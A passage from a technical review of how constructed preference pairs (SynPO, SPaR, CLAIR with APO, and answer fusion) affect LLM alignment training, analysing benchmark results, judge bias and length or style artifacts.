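| None (initial model) | 6.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| UltraFeedback pairs | 21.5 | 20.8 | 16.8 | 22.0 | 19.8 | 23.2 |
| Sampling-Ranking, round 4 | 11.6 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 14.2 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| Self-Rewarding, round 4 | 26.1 | 28.0 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 25.6 | 25.0 |
| SynPO, round 1 | 13.3 | 15.3 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 11.6 |
| SynPO, round 2 | 25.7 | 28.1 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 24.1 | 24.6 |
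| SynPO, round 3 | 31.7 | 33.8 | 24.1 | 28.6 | 31.5 | 32.5 |
| SynPO, round 4 | 34.0 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 32.1 | 33.6 | 31.4 |

Sampling-Ranking is the most informative baseline. The model writes five answers to each prompt, and the scoring model picks the best and worst, much as in West-of-N. Dong and colleagues kept the scoring models, loss, amount of data and source of prompts the same as for SynPO, so the large gap between the two methods comes from the responses. Sampling-Ranking can only choose among answers the model already writes, whereas SynPO's improver adds writing it learned from GPT-4 Turbo.

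The choice of prompts matters much less. In a separate test on Llama3, Dong and colleagues ran one round of each method on four sets of 20,000 prompts. SynPO had the higher length-controlled win rate on every set, by 9 to 16 points.

### How much comes from GPT-4 Turbo

Dong and colleagues also tested what the seed answers could do without the loop. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama3 scored:

| Use of the seed answers | LC | Raw |
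|---|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's answers | 20.1 | 19.7 |
| Preference training: GPT-4 Turbo's answers over the initial model's | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| SFT, then preference training: GPT-4 Turbo's answers over the new model's | 24.6 | 20.9 |
| The same, with two passes over the pairs | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| SynPO, round 4 | 32.1 | 33.6 |

SFT followed by preference training on the seed answers already yields 19 of the 27 length-controlled points that SynPO adds to the initial model. SynPO gains a further 7.5 points from the same seed answers, but it also uses up to 40,000 pairs on new prompts. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the small amount of seed data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that DPO's results depend more on the quality of the chosen responses than on the quality of the rejected ones. If this also holds for SimPO, much of SynPO's success comes from putting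 GPT-4 Turbo-like text on the chosen side.

GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge in both benchmarks and the opponent in AlpacaEval. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) lists model judges' preference for their own output as a known bias. Training a model to write like GPT-4 Turbo and then having GPT-4 Turbo grade it can easily inflate its score. On AlpacaEval's leaderboard, the final Mistral model has a raw win rate of 36.4%, compared with 15.8% for OpenAI's June 2023 GPT-4. After the length correction, the rates are 34.0% and 30.2%. It is hard to believe that a model with 7 billion parameters gave better answers than GPT-4.

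Benchmarks with fixed answers avoid this bias. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines six of them, SynPO raised Mistral's average from 58.2 to 61.4 and Llama3's from 63.3 to 68.3. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, accounts for 82% of Mistral's gain and 61% of Llama3's. Training on UltraFeedback's judged pairs also raised TruthfulQA scores, by 10 to 14 points compared with SynPO's 16 to 18, so most of that improvement does not depend on refinement. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not change. The answers may still have improved, because a response can become clearer or more complete without the model knowing more.

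Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 34.7% to 25.3% by the third round, then recovered to 31.1%. Dong and colleagues blame PairRM, the small scoring model that filtered Mistral's pairs, because Llama3 improved with a larger one. But Sampling-Ranking also used PairRM and reached 36.9% in its best round. The improver probably wrote some polished but wrong solutions that PairRM failed to catch, so the refined answers in those pairs were wrongly labelled as preferred.

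### What the win rates suggest about length

Dong and colleagues do not report response lengths, so the two AlpacaEval win rates are the best available clue. The length correction estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's, so a raw win rate below the corrected one suggests answers shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, and a higher one suggests longer answers. Geng and colleagues suspect that this correction lowered the score of one of their models, which wrote about 200 characters more per answer than a comparison model.

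Both initial models have raw rates below their corrected rates. From the first round of SynPO onward, both models' raw rates are above their corrected rates, whereas Sampling-Ranking never reverses the order. SynPO probably does so because it lengthens the models' answers from much shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's to about the same length or slightly longer.

Imitation alone accounts for part of this shift. After SFT on the seed answers, with no preference pairs, Llama3's two win rates are nearly equal (20.1% and 19.7%). Preference training on the seed answers then moves the raw rate below the corrected one again, and a second pass widens the gap. So using GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the chosen responses does not always make a model more verbose. In those runs, the rejected responses came from a model that had already learned to imitate GPT-4 Turbo, so the chosen and rejected responses may have differed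 little in length. SynPO's rejected responses always come from the initial model, which probably keeps the length difference large.

The reversal doesn't show that length caused the gains. Mistral's raw win rate rose by 32.8 points and its length-controlled win rate by 27.4, so by simple subtraction the length correction removes about a sixth of the improvement. For Llama3 the share is about an eighth. Some of the extra length may also have been useful to readers. But the correction adjusts only for length. The length-controlled win rate still includes any effect of headings, lists, tone and favourite phrases, and the improver may have passed on any of these.

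Dong and colleagues did not test a reward model trained on SynPO's pairs. Such a test could help separate these explanations, and even a count of how often the rewrite was longer than the rejected response would help.

### Refining with less change

*SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), published two months after SynPO, aims to fix the fault in an answer while changing as little else as possible. It starts from an answer that fails to follow an instruction. A refiner, trained from the same base model as the answering model, searches a tree of possible revisions until it finds one it judges correct. The answering model then trains with DPO, using the revision as the chosen response and the failed answer as the rejected one.

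They tested the reasoning behind this design with two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to write a certain letter a given number of times, in uppercase or lowercase. The rejected responses were always lowercase and had the wrong count. The chosen responses were lowercase in one version of the data and uppercase in the other. With uppercase chosen responses, the model quickly learned to write capitals, but it learned to count less well than when both responses were lowercase. The other task was to write a story with a set first and last sentence. Training on pairs that shared the same story improved the model, while training on pairs with two different stories left it worse than before.

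The letter task almost directly demonstrates the problem with constructed pairs. Every label was correct, and the model still learned the irrelevant feature faster than the relevant one. This is a DPO result on a toy task, though, so it may not carry over to explicit reward models.

On realistic prompts, three rounds of SPaR raised Llama3-8B-Instruct from 77.9% to 81.8% on IFEval, compared with 79.3% for Self-Rewarding. A program checks whether responses follow IFEval's instructions, such as word counts and required keywords, so matching a GPT-4 judge's preferences doesn't raise the score. Leaving out the refinement data lowered the score by 2.6 points on the strictest measure. SPaR's gains are far smaller than SynPO's on AlpacaEval but easier to interpret.

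SPaR's weak point is that the refiner judges its own refinements. On 200 test cases, the final refiner judged 90.5% of its own refinements correct, while GPT-4o accepted 79.0%. When it judged refinements from earlier versions of itself, its acceptance rate was within about three points of GPT-4o's. If GPT-4o is right, about a fifth of the final refiner's refinements still don't follow the instruction, and the refiner would accept many of them as chosen responses.

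### When refinement stops helping

Refinement is also less likely to improve an answer when it is repeated. Cayir and colleagues had a single model, such as Llama 3.3-70B, refine an answer repeatedly, either with no check or with the same model judging each revision and stopping when it preferred the previous one. Without the judge, the answers grew wordier, and the fifth revision beat the second in only 33% of comparisons, compared with 81% with the judge. Part of that difference comes from selection, because an answer reaches a fifth revision only if the judge has approved all the earlier ones.

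When Cayir and colleagues repeated the comparisons with the answers in random order, the judge always confirmed that the first revision beat the original. Agreement fell to 80% within four revisions and to about 50% by the time the chain stopped, while the text kept getting longer. A dataset that labels every later revision as better would therefore contain many nearly random labels.

Refinement can also shorten answers. The same process cut length by 52% when it started from answers deliberately made verbose with GPT-4. But Cayir and colleagues only ran SFT on the final answers, so their experiments do not show what a reward model would learn from the pairs.

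Even a single revision doesn't always improve an answer. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) tested refinement guided by critiques from several judge models and found that no judge's critiques improved the answers overall. Most revised answers were very similar to the originals, and the critiques focused too much on style. A reward model trained on pairs built this way would learn mostly about style.

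Recent work deals with these problems in different ways. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the base model repairs its own weak chains of reasoning while keeping the original strategy, and a repaired chain stays only if its utility score rises. Both chains therefore come from the same model, and the label depends on the score. *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (2025) still bases the label on how a chain was made, always choosing a compact rewrite over raw chains that reached the correct answer. Since the rejected chains are correct too, the model has to learn something other than whether the answer is right. The stated aim is to reward compact and sufficient reasoning, but any other habit of the rewriter would predict the label equally well.

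*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) refines the prompt instead of the answer. The model being trained writes two answers to a prompt, and if either scores below a threshold, a revision step rewrites the prompt and the model answers again. Both answers in the resulting pair are unedited outputs of the same model, so neither contains traces of rewriting.

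## Minimal revisions over originals: CLAIR

Like other refinement methods, CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions) uses a revised answer as the chosen response. A stronger model revises an answer from the model in training, with instructions to make the smallest change that improves it. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues released CLAIR in August 2024, four months before SPaR.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues prompted the stronger model to act as a teacher and "minimally improve a student's answer". The new answer had to be clearer, more correct and more engaging, copy over every part that didn't need correcting, and not mention the revision. They also discarded revisions that changed the length too much, which happened mainly when the model misunderstood the prompt. About 29,000 pairs remained from 32,000 prompts.

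### Why a smaller change should help

In an invented example, someone asks how to soft-boil an egg, and the model gives a cooking time that is twice too long:

| Version | Text | Word overlap with the raw output |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output | Boil the egg for 12 minutes, then put it in cold water. The white will be firm and the yolk runny. | |
| Minimal revision | Boil the egg for 6 minutes, then put it in cold water. The white will be firm and the yolk runny. | 90% |
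| Full rewrite | Great question! For a perfect soft-boiled egg, lower it gently into boiling water and cook for **exactly 6 minutes**. Then move it to an ice bath. Enjoy that silky yolk! | 21% |

The overlap is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. Both new versions fix the error. The rewrite also adds a compliment, bold type and nine extra words, and a reward model could lower its loss by learning to favor any of them. The minimal revision leaves fewer wrong explanations of the preference. "Smaller numbers are better" would still fit, but other pairs will soon contradict it. Compliments and bold type from one model tend to recur across the dataset. RLCD's matched prompts serve the same purpose as minimal revisions.

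A result from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* helps to explain why recurring differences do so much damage. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 1, this model imitates the chosen responses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. If the stronger model opens with a compliment twice as often as the weaker one, that opening multiplies an answer's weight by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. The formula is a rough guide, because real training stops well short of this minimum and a CLAIR revision is not independent of its original. But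 it suggests that DPO exaggerates habits that SFT would copy, and therefore needs cleaner pairs.

### Anchored Preference Optimization

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw a separate problem in the DPO loss. Suppose the chosen responses are worth 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones 6, but the model in training already writes answers worth 9. Making the chosen responses more probable would make the model worse. DPO does not prevent this, because its loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the two responses.

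Their solution, Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), also specifies which way each reward should move. An implicit reward of zero means that a response is as probable as it was before training. With $r_c$ and $r_r$ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the two main versions are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma(r_c)+\sigma(r_r), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}}=\sigma(r_c)-\sigma(r_c-r_r)$$

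The table below applies the three losses to cases where the chosen response leads by exactly one point:

| Chosen reward | Rejected reward | DPO loss | APO-zero loss | APO-down loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | +0.5 | 0.31 | −0.20 | 0.09 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.31 | −0.24 | −0.11 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.31 | −0.20 | −0.35 |

DPO treats the three cases as equally good. APO-zero favors the second, where the chosen response has become more probable and the rejected one less probable, so it suits chosen responses that are better than what the model already writes. APO-down favors the third, where both have become less probable, so it suits chosen responses that are worse than what the model already writes.

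*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) uses APO-zero to train speech models and points out that the method's gradients shrink as the scores move away from zero. This should also limit how far training exaggerates a habit.

### The four datasets

The comparison covers the four datasets introduced earlier. In the on-policy judge dataset, GPT-4-turbo picked the better of two answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model in training. The off-policy judge dataset uses UltraFeedback's existing judged answers, and about 80% of its chosen responses came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the stronger-preferred dataset, the chosen response was always GPT-4-turbo's and the rejected one was always Llama's.

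| Dataset | Pairs | Token overlap | Edit distance in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 29,000 | 43.1% | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | 32,000 | 39.1% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | 29,000 | 18.1% | 1,203 |
| Stronger preferred | 29,000 | 24.4% | 1,607 |

Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one response into the other. It is low for the off-policy dataset because its answers are shorter. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues do not give the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses.

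The CLAIR paper says its method produces the best contrasts "by a wide margin", but the overlap between an original and its revision is only four points higher than between two separate Llama answers. The revisions were also less minimal than the name suggests, with an edit distance of 1,108 characters, equivalent to adding about 180 words.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with five losses, for 18 passes over the data, and tested it after every pass. The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, on which GPT-3.5-turbo only checks whether the model's answer matches. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 41.45% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version. The table shows the best gain over the 18 tests, in percentage points, for June and then August:

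| Loss | CLAIR | On-policy judge | Off-policy judge | Stronger preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.55 / 5.05 | 4.00 / 5.20 | 1.10 / 4.30 | −5.00 / −3.10 |
| KTO-pair | 2.15 / 4.65 | 2.45 / 5.05 | −1.00 / 4.05 | −1.20 / 2.25 |
| SFT on chosen responses | 0.95 / 2.70 | 0.65 / 4.20 | −1.95 / 2.85 | 2.45 / 5.05 |
| APO-zero | 7.65 / 5.95 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 0.80 / 4.65 | −1.70 / −4.85 |
| APO-down | −1.05 / −1.20 | 3.65 / 4.25 | 2.70 / 4.80 | −6.50 / 1.65 |

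(KTO-pair resembles APO-zero but measures the rewards against the model's overall drift from the reference, not against zero.)

CLAIR with APO-zero had the highest score on both versions. Its gain on the June version closed 45% of the gap between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4-turbo. As predicted, APO-zero worked best for CLAIR, where the chosen responses are mostly better than Llama's own, and APO-down worked best for the off-policy dataset, where they are mostly worse. Training on CLAIR with APO-down lowered the model's score below its starting point. DPO's rewards on held-out pairs first rose as in APO-zero and then fell as in APO-down, which may be why training on CLAIR with DPO improved the June score so little.

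The stronger-preferred dataset does not fit this pattern. Its chosen responses come from a much better model, so APO-zero should have suited it, but it lowered the score on both versions. Only SFT raised the score, along with KTO-pair and APO-down on the August version. Choosing the right direction for each reward is evidently not enough when the pairs differ in too many other ways.

### How much minimal contrast explains

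CLAIR and the stronger-preferred dataset give the best test of minimal contrast. In both, Llama wrote the rejected responses and GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen ones, but in CLAIR the chosen responses are revisions of Llama's, while in the stronger-preferred dataset they are GPT-4-turbo's own answers. With the four losses that use both responses, CLAIR did better in seven of eight comparisons, by 2.4 to 10.8 points. With SFT, which uses only the chosen responses, the stronger-preferred dataset did better on both versions of the benchmark. Since GPT-4-turbo's own answers were better than its revisions for imitation, lower quality can't easily explain why they did worse when contrasted with Llama's responses. Exaggerated incidental differences between the chosen and rejected responses can explain it.

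This is compatible with the finding of *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. In that paper's cleanest test, which kept the chosen responses fixed and changed the rejected ones, a larger quality gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points to the length-controlled win rate. The test varied how much better the chosen response was, whereas CLAIR tries to reduce differences unrelated to quality.

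CLAIR's lead over the on-policy judge dataset is weaker evidence. The two have similar overlap, but CLAIR also has the benefit of GPT-4-turbo's corrections. It led by 3.0 points on the June version of the test and 0.6 on the August version. The June version has 988 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and picking the best of 18 results on the test itself adds uncertainty. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the on-policy dataset led, with a best length-controlled gain of 7.6 points to CLAIR's 5.1.

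Another experiment in the same paper gives further reason for caution. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues split each pair into two separate training examples and used an unpaired version of APO-zero. APO-zero scores the two responses separately, so the total loss over the dataset should be the same, apart from a constant. Yet CLAIR's best June gain fell from 7.65 points to 1.40, while the on-policy dataset's fell only from 4.65 to 4.35. Possibly, when an answer and its revision are in the same batch, the updates from their shared text largely cancel, so the model learns mostly from the edits. That would support the case for minimal contrast. But the result could also mean that these scores are very sensitive to details of training.

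It is also unclear what the model learned. More than half of CLAIR's June gain came from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. Training on 29,000 revised chat answers probably did not teach the model that many new facts. The model may have learned to give a definite answer more often, or to phrase answers in a way the checker accepts.

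The harm from the stronger-preferred dataset did not show up on held-out pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked the implicit rewards on 100 held-out pairs from each dataset, and the curves for CLAIR and the stronger-preferred dataset looked very similar. In both cases, the model learned to separate chosen from rejected responses, but the effects on MixEval-Hard were completely different.

### What a careful reviser leaves behind

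A minimal revision can still contain the reviser's habits, like the remark about Paris as a culinary capital in the restaurant example. The request for a more engaging answer probably encourages such additions. Before training, Llama also assigned much higher probability to its own answers than to the chosen responses, both in CLAIR and in the stronger-preferred dataset. Even after careful editing, then, it was still clear which response another model had revised.

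Editing can make a remaining habit a more reliable clue to the label. Suppose a closing remark appears in 3% of raw outputs and 30% of chosen responses. If another model writes the chosen responses from scratch, then in pairs where only one response has the remark, that response is the chosen one 93% of the time. If a reviser instead keeps every existing remark and adds new ones, it is the chosen one every time. Minimal editing should make such additions rarer, but Geng and colleagues' experiment with section headers shows how much DPO can amplify a single consistent difference.

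Length seems to be one feature that CLAIR did not control. After APO-zero training, the CLAIR model's answers were 520 characters longer than before, compared with 243 for the model trained on the stronger-preferred dataset. With DPO, the increases were 966 and 597. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that a reviser could be designed not to add length. They leave open how much revision is best and propose testing this with a series of datasets with increasingly heavy edits.

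The CLAIR researchers did not train an explicit reward model, though they expect one trained on spurious differences to be less accurate. APO's advantage would not carry over directly, because an explicit reward model doesn't generate answers, so it has no answer probabilities that training could move the wrong way. The DPO results are the closest match, since DPO also uses the Bradley-Terry loss. With DPO, the CLAIR dataset clearly beat the stronger-preferred dataset but did worse than the on-policy judge dataset on both versions of the benchmark. These results support using smaller edits rather than full rewrites to construct pairs, but they don't support choosing constructed pairs over judged ones.

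Explicit reward models can respond to a small stylistic habit. *Not X, but When* (2026) tested five of them on Mandarin answers containing the construction "not X, but Y" and on nearly identical versions without it. Some scored the original higher even where the contrast was unnecessary. The experiment doesn't show how the models acquired this preference, but the construction is a good example of a habit that could survive minimal editing.

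### Later tests and uses

The poor result for the stronger-preferred dataset also appeared in at least one other setting. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, trained two small Llama models with DPO on pairs where Gemma-2-9B's answer was always labelled as preferred over Mistral-7B's. The models scored below their starting point on six of eight benchmark scores and picked up stylistic features such as Gemma's more frequent emojis. Training on the same pairs after a reward model had relabelled them, which changed about 30% of the labels, raised all eight scores above the starting point. Relabelling corrected mistakes, but it also meant that the preferred answer no longer always came from Gemma, so it is unclear from this experiment which change mattered more.

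Always preferring the larger model's answer can still work. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, follows Geng and colleagues in using pairs where Qwen3 32B's answer is preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's. Both answers come from the same model family, which may reduce the stylistic differences between them.

Huang and Goyal also tested whether similar pairs make better training data when no reviser is used to create them. Across their datasets, a larger edit distance between paired responses went with smaller gains (a correlation of −0.51). But when they selected the most similar pairs from Llama-2-7B's own answers, the model's length-controlled win rate reached only 14.8%, up from 12.6% before training. Selecting pairs with a large reward gap relative to how much the responses differed raised it to 22.4%. Similarity therefore helps only if the chosen response is still clearly better.

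Argilla's *Contrastive Learning From AI Revisions (CLAIR)* documents a ready-made version of the CLAIR data recipe, and the training library TRL includes APO. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related method that starts with existing preference pairs and rewrites the chosen response so that training concentrates on the most important differences. Meta also used human revisions for Llama 3.1, though apparently more to raise quality than to keep the changes small.

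The largest documented use of CLAIR is in Liquid AI's small language models. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), a jury of models picked the best and worst of several answers to each prompt, and for instruction-following data, CLAIR then refined the best answer. Unlike in the original recipe, the rejected response is not the answer that was revised, so the pair no longer has minimal contrast. The report credits CLAIR for LFM2's strong instruction following, but it bases this on comparisons with other developers' models, which differ in many other respects.

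## Fused answers over single outputs

CLAIR revises one answer and tries to keep most of it. In fusion, a model reads several answers to the same prompt and writes a new one that combines them. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with selection, which keeps one of the existing answers. The usual method of selection is best-of-N, which scores N answers with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. A constructed pair based on fusion would mark the fused answer as chosen and one of its source answers as rejected.

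Model fusion is a different technique with a similar name. *InfiFPO* describes it as combining several language models into one stronger model through lightweight training. This often means training one model on the outputs of several others, which doesn't require merging their answers.

### From LLM-Blender to Mixture-of-Agents

Jiang, Ren and Lin introduced LLM-Blender in 2023. Its ranking model, PairRM, compares answers from several language models in pairs and picks the best few, and a second model merges them. SynPO later used PairRM to filter Mistral's pairs.

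*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) arranges language models in layers. Each model sees all the answers from the previous layer before it writes its own, and one model in the last layer writes the final answer. A system built only from open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o.

A follow-up, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Alignment Through Collective Intelligence of Open-Source LLMS*, used a two-layer version to produce training data. Four models proposed answers and Qwen1.5-110B merged them. With GPT-4 models as judges, the fused answers and the five models scored as follows:

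| Answers from | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 62.5 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 52.3 | 54.4 |
| WizardLM-8x22B | 51.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen1.5-110B (the merging model) | 43.9 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | 38.1 | 45.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.3 | 55.2 |

The fused answers beat those of every contributing model, including the one that did the merging. Their ten-point lead on AlpacaEval remains after the length correction, so length alone is unlikely to explain it. But the correction doesn't account for how many ideas an answer fits into a given length.

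### Fusion against best-of-N

*Making, not Taking, the Best of N* (Khairi, D'souza et al., 2025) compares fusion with selection by giving both methods the same candidate answers. Selection used a reward model developed in-house. For fusion, Command A, a model with 111 billion parameters, was asked to compare the candidates' strengths and weaknesses and then write an answer that combined the best of them. Most candidates came in groups of five, either from one model or from five different ones.

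| Test | Fused | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's preference, candidates from Command A | 51% | 41% |
| GPT-4o's preference, candidates from Aya Expanse 8B | 62% | 35% |
| Correct answers to geography questions, candidates from five models | 58.6% | 49.8% |
| Correct answers to school maths problems | 91.5% | 92.3% |

(The first two rows are averages over 11 languages, with ties making up the remainder. The maths row is an average over seven.)

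The Aya result is harder to interpret than the Command A result because a much larger model did the fusing, so some of the advantage may come from that model writing better. Command A wrote both the candidates and the fused answers in its own test, and the fused answers still won more often than they lost.

The geography result is the best evidence in the table that fusion can improve an answer's content. Command A alone was right 40.5% of the time and the best of the five models 48.9%, so the fused answers must have drawn on knowledge spread across the candidates. The translation results also suggest that fusion can improve content, since the source text fixes what a translation should cover and leaves little room for extra material. An automatic metric rated fused translations above selected ones in all ten target languages, and above the best available candidate in three of them.

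It is less clear what GPT-4o rewarded in the open-ended comparisons, because Khairi and colleagues do not report the lengths of the fused and selected answers or correct their win rates for length.

### How often the label would be right

Excluding ties, GPT-4o preferred the fused answer to the selected one in 55% of the Command A comparisons and 64% of the Aya ones. In a fused-over-raw dataset, the fused answer would probably be preferred more often, because the rejected response would usually be an ordinary candidate rather than the best of five.

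Another test by Khairi and colleagues allows a rough estimate for that case. On 1,000 UltraFeedback prompts, single answers from Command A won 57.9% of comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while answers fused from five models won 65.4%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a fused answer would therefore beat a single Command A answer about 58% of the time. When all five candidates came from DeepSeek-V3, fusing them won 59.0% of comparisons with Gemini, barely more than the 58.9% from picking the best one.

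The label can also be wrong when one contributor is much stronger than the rest. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), a model judge gave fused answers an average score of 69.1 on 100 research tasks. Grok alone scored 50.2, but Claude alone scored 70.5. A rule that always prefers the fused answer would train a reward model on many wrong comparisons if the rejected answers were Claude's.

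### Why fused answers make more points

Khairi and colleagues print a fused response to the question of whether audience interaction can improve a comedian's delivery and stage presence. The fused answer has about 280 words, six headings and 17 list items, and its first sentence is copied from Qwen3's answer. Two sections explain how interaction helps, which is what the user asked. Others list types of interaction, things that can go wrong and three famous comedians. Each item is reasonable by itself, but together they are more than a yes-or-no question needed.

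A fusor (the model that does the fusing) tends to produce this kind of answer because its input contains every point that any candidate made. Suppose there are 12 possible points to make in reply to a prompt, and each of five candidates includes each point with probability one half. One candidate contains six points on average, and the five together contain nearly all 12. Even if the fusor drops 30% of these at random, its answer contains about eight points, and it has more points than a given candidate 76% of the time.

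In that invented case, a scorer that only counts points would match the fused-over-raw label in 76% of pairs. A scorer that made the same judgements as GPT-4o would match it in about 58%, if the estimate above is right. A reward model could therefore lower its loss more by learning to count points than to judge them.

This artifact can be present even when answers are the same length. In the comedian example, Command A's own answer uses three sentences and an example to explain how interaction connects a comedian with the audience, while the fused answer covers the same idea in one sentence. A fusor that compresses like this can add many points without adding many words, so a dataset with matched lengths could still teach a preference for coverage. Counting list items or distinct claims would be a better check than comparing lengths.

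Candidates' mistakes accumulate as well. If each candidate has a 20% chance of containing a false claim, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five does. The fusor can sometimes spot the error because the other candidates disagree with it. This might help more with factual questions than with maths, where an answer has to follow one line of reasoning from start to finish.

### The missing experiment

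Nobody seems to have published a study that trains a reward model or runs DPO on pairs labelled only by the rule that fused answers beat single outputs. The two main studies of fused training data use the fused answers as SFT targets instead.

Wang, Xie and colleagues come closest, because their method includes a DPO stage. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate fused answers, which raised its length-controlled win rate from 22.3% to 43.8%. Training it instead to imitate the best of five single answers, chosen by the reward model ArmoRM, raised the rate to 35.6%. For DPO, they sampled five answers from the model trained on fused answers and had a panel of models compare every pair. The highest-ranked answer became the chosen response and the lowest-ranked one the rejected response. This raised the win rate to 57.2%, but both responses were single outputs, not fused answers. The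 paper's phrase "MoA as a reward model" refers to the prompted panel, not to a reward model trained on fused answers.

Khairi and colleagues' SFT results are less consistent. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 111-billion-parameter model won 46.3% of comparisons when trained on fused answers and 43.8% when trained on selected answers. But when GPT-4o compared the two trained versions directly, the one trained on selected answers was slightly ahead in nine of 11 languages. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the version trained on selected answers was ahead in all 11. So fused answers may not be better even as examples to imitate.

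We have to use the refinement studies to infer what a reward model would learn from fused pairs. SPaR's letter task and the CLAIR experiments both suggest that training suffers when the two responses differ in ways unrelated to quality. The two responses in a fused pair probably differ in many such ways. When Khairi and colleagues traced fused text back to five answers from Command A, no single answer supplied more than 24% of it, so a fused answer is closer to a full rewrite of any one source than to a minimal revision.

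In one respect fusion may be safer than refinement. In the same analysis, only 6% to 12% of the fused text matched none of the candidates, so the fusor added little wording of its own. SynPO's improver, by contrast, paraphrased freely. A reward model trained on fused pairs might learn fewer of the rewriter's pet phrases, though the fusor still decides the order and layout. (The method matches strings of characters and mentions no minimum length for a match, so it may overstate how much was copied.)

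A fairer version of the recipe would have the fusor write both responses. It could fuse five answers for the chosen response and rewrite just one of them for the rejected response, under the same instructions and length limit. Both would then have the fusor's style. The chosen response would probably still cover more, so someone would have to check whether readers wanted the extra points.

### Pairing answers from the same source

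Two model-fusion methods learn from several models without pairing one model's answer against another's. In *FuseChat-3.0*, Yang, Wan and colleagues (2025) worried that such pairs would reward differences of style, a reasonable concern given evidence that models can learn to recognise a generator. They sampled five answers to each chat prompt from each of four large models and scored them with ArmoRM. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring answer from the same model as the rejected one. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by 0.01 to 0.1, to exclude near-ties and extreme contrasts.

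According to *FuseChat-3.0*, this pairing "eliminates the reward bias" that comes from mixing styles. It does stop the generator's identity from being a clue to the label, since each model's habits can appear in both preferred and rejected answers. But as with West-of-N, any preference the scoring model has for length can still carry over into the pairs.

For maths and code, the labels have a firmer basis because the chosen response has the correct answer or passes the tests, and the rejected one doesn't. But each pair consists of the correct answer that ArmoRM scores highest and the incorrect one it scores lowest, which can add a difference in style to a pair that already differs in correctness. Picking at random from the correct answers and from the incorrect ones would avoid this.

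The whole procedure, including an SFT stage, raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores by an average of 6.8 points over 14 benchmarks. Scores rose by 37.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 30.1 on Arena-Hard, where a model judges the answers, and by an average of about 2.3 points on the other 12. These gains do not isolate the effect of same-source pairing.

Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *FuseRL*, also form pairs within each model's answers, but they use pairs from all four source models for every prompt. Each pair counts towards the loss in proportion to a weight

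$$w_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\alpha)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(r_k/\alpha)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward score of source model $i$'s best answer, $K$ is the number of source models and $\alpha$ controls how sharply the weights favour the top scorer. With $\alpha=0.01$, for example, a model whose best answer scores 0.17 gets 2.7 times the weight of one whose best answer scores 0.16. The reward model's taste for one generator can therefore increase that generator's influence, but it never decides a label between two generators.

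Zhong and colleagues argue that using several sources makes training less dependent on the quirks of any one. Their proof assumes that each source contributes an independent bias with the same average $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Weighted averaging reduces the variance, to $\sigma^2/4$ if four sources have equal weight, but leaves the average bias at $\mu$. So combining sources can dilute a bias that only one model has, but if the reward model prefers longer answers from all four, the combined pairs will favour length just as much.

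## Reward models and judges trained on edited or deliberately worsened answers

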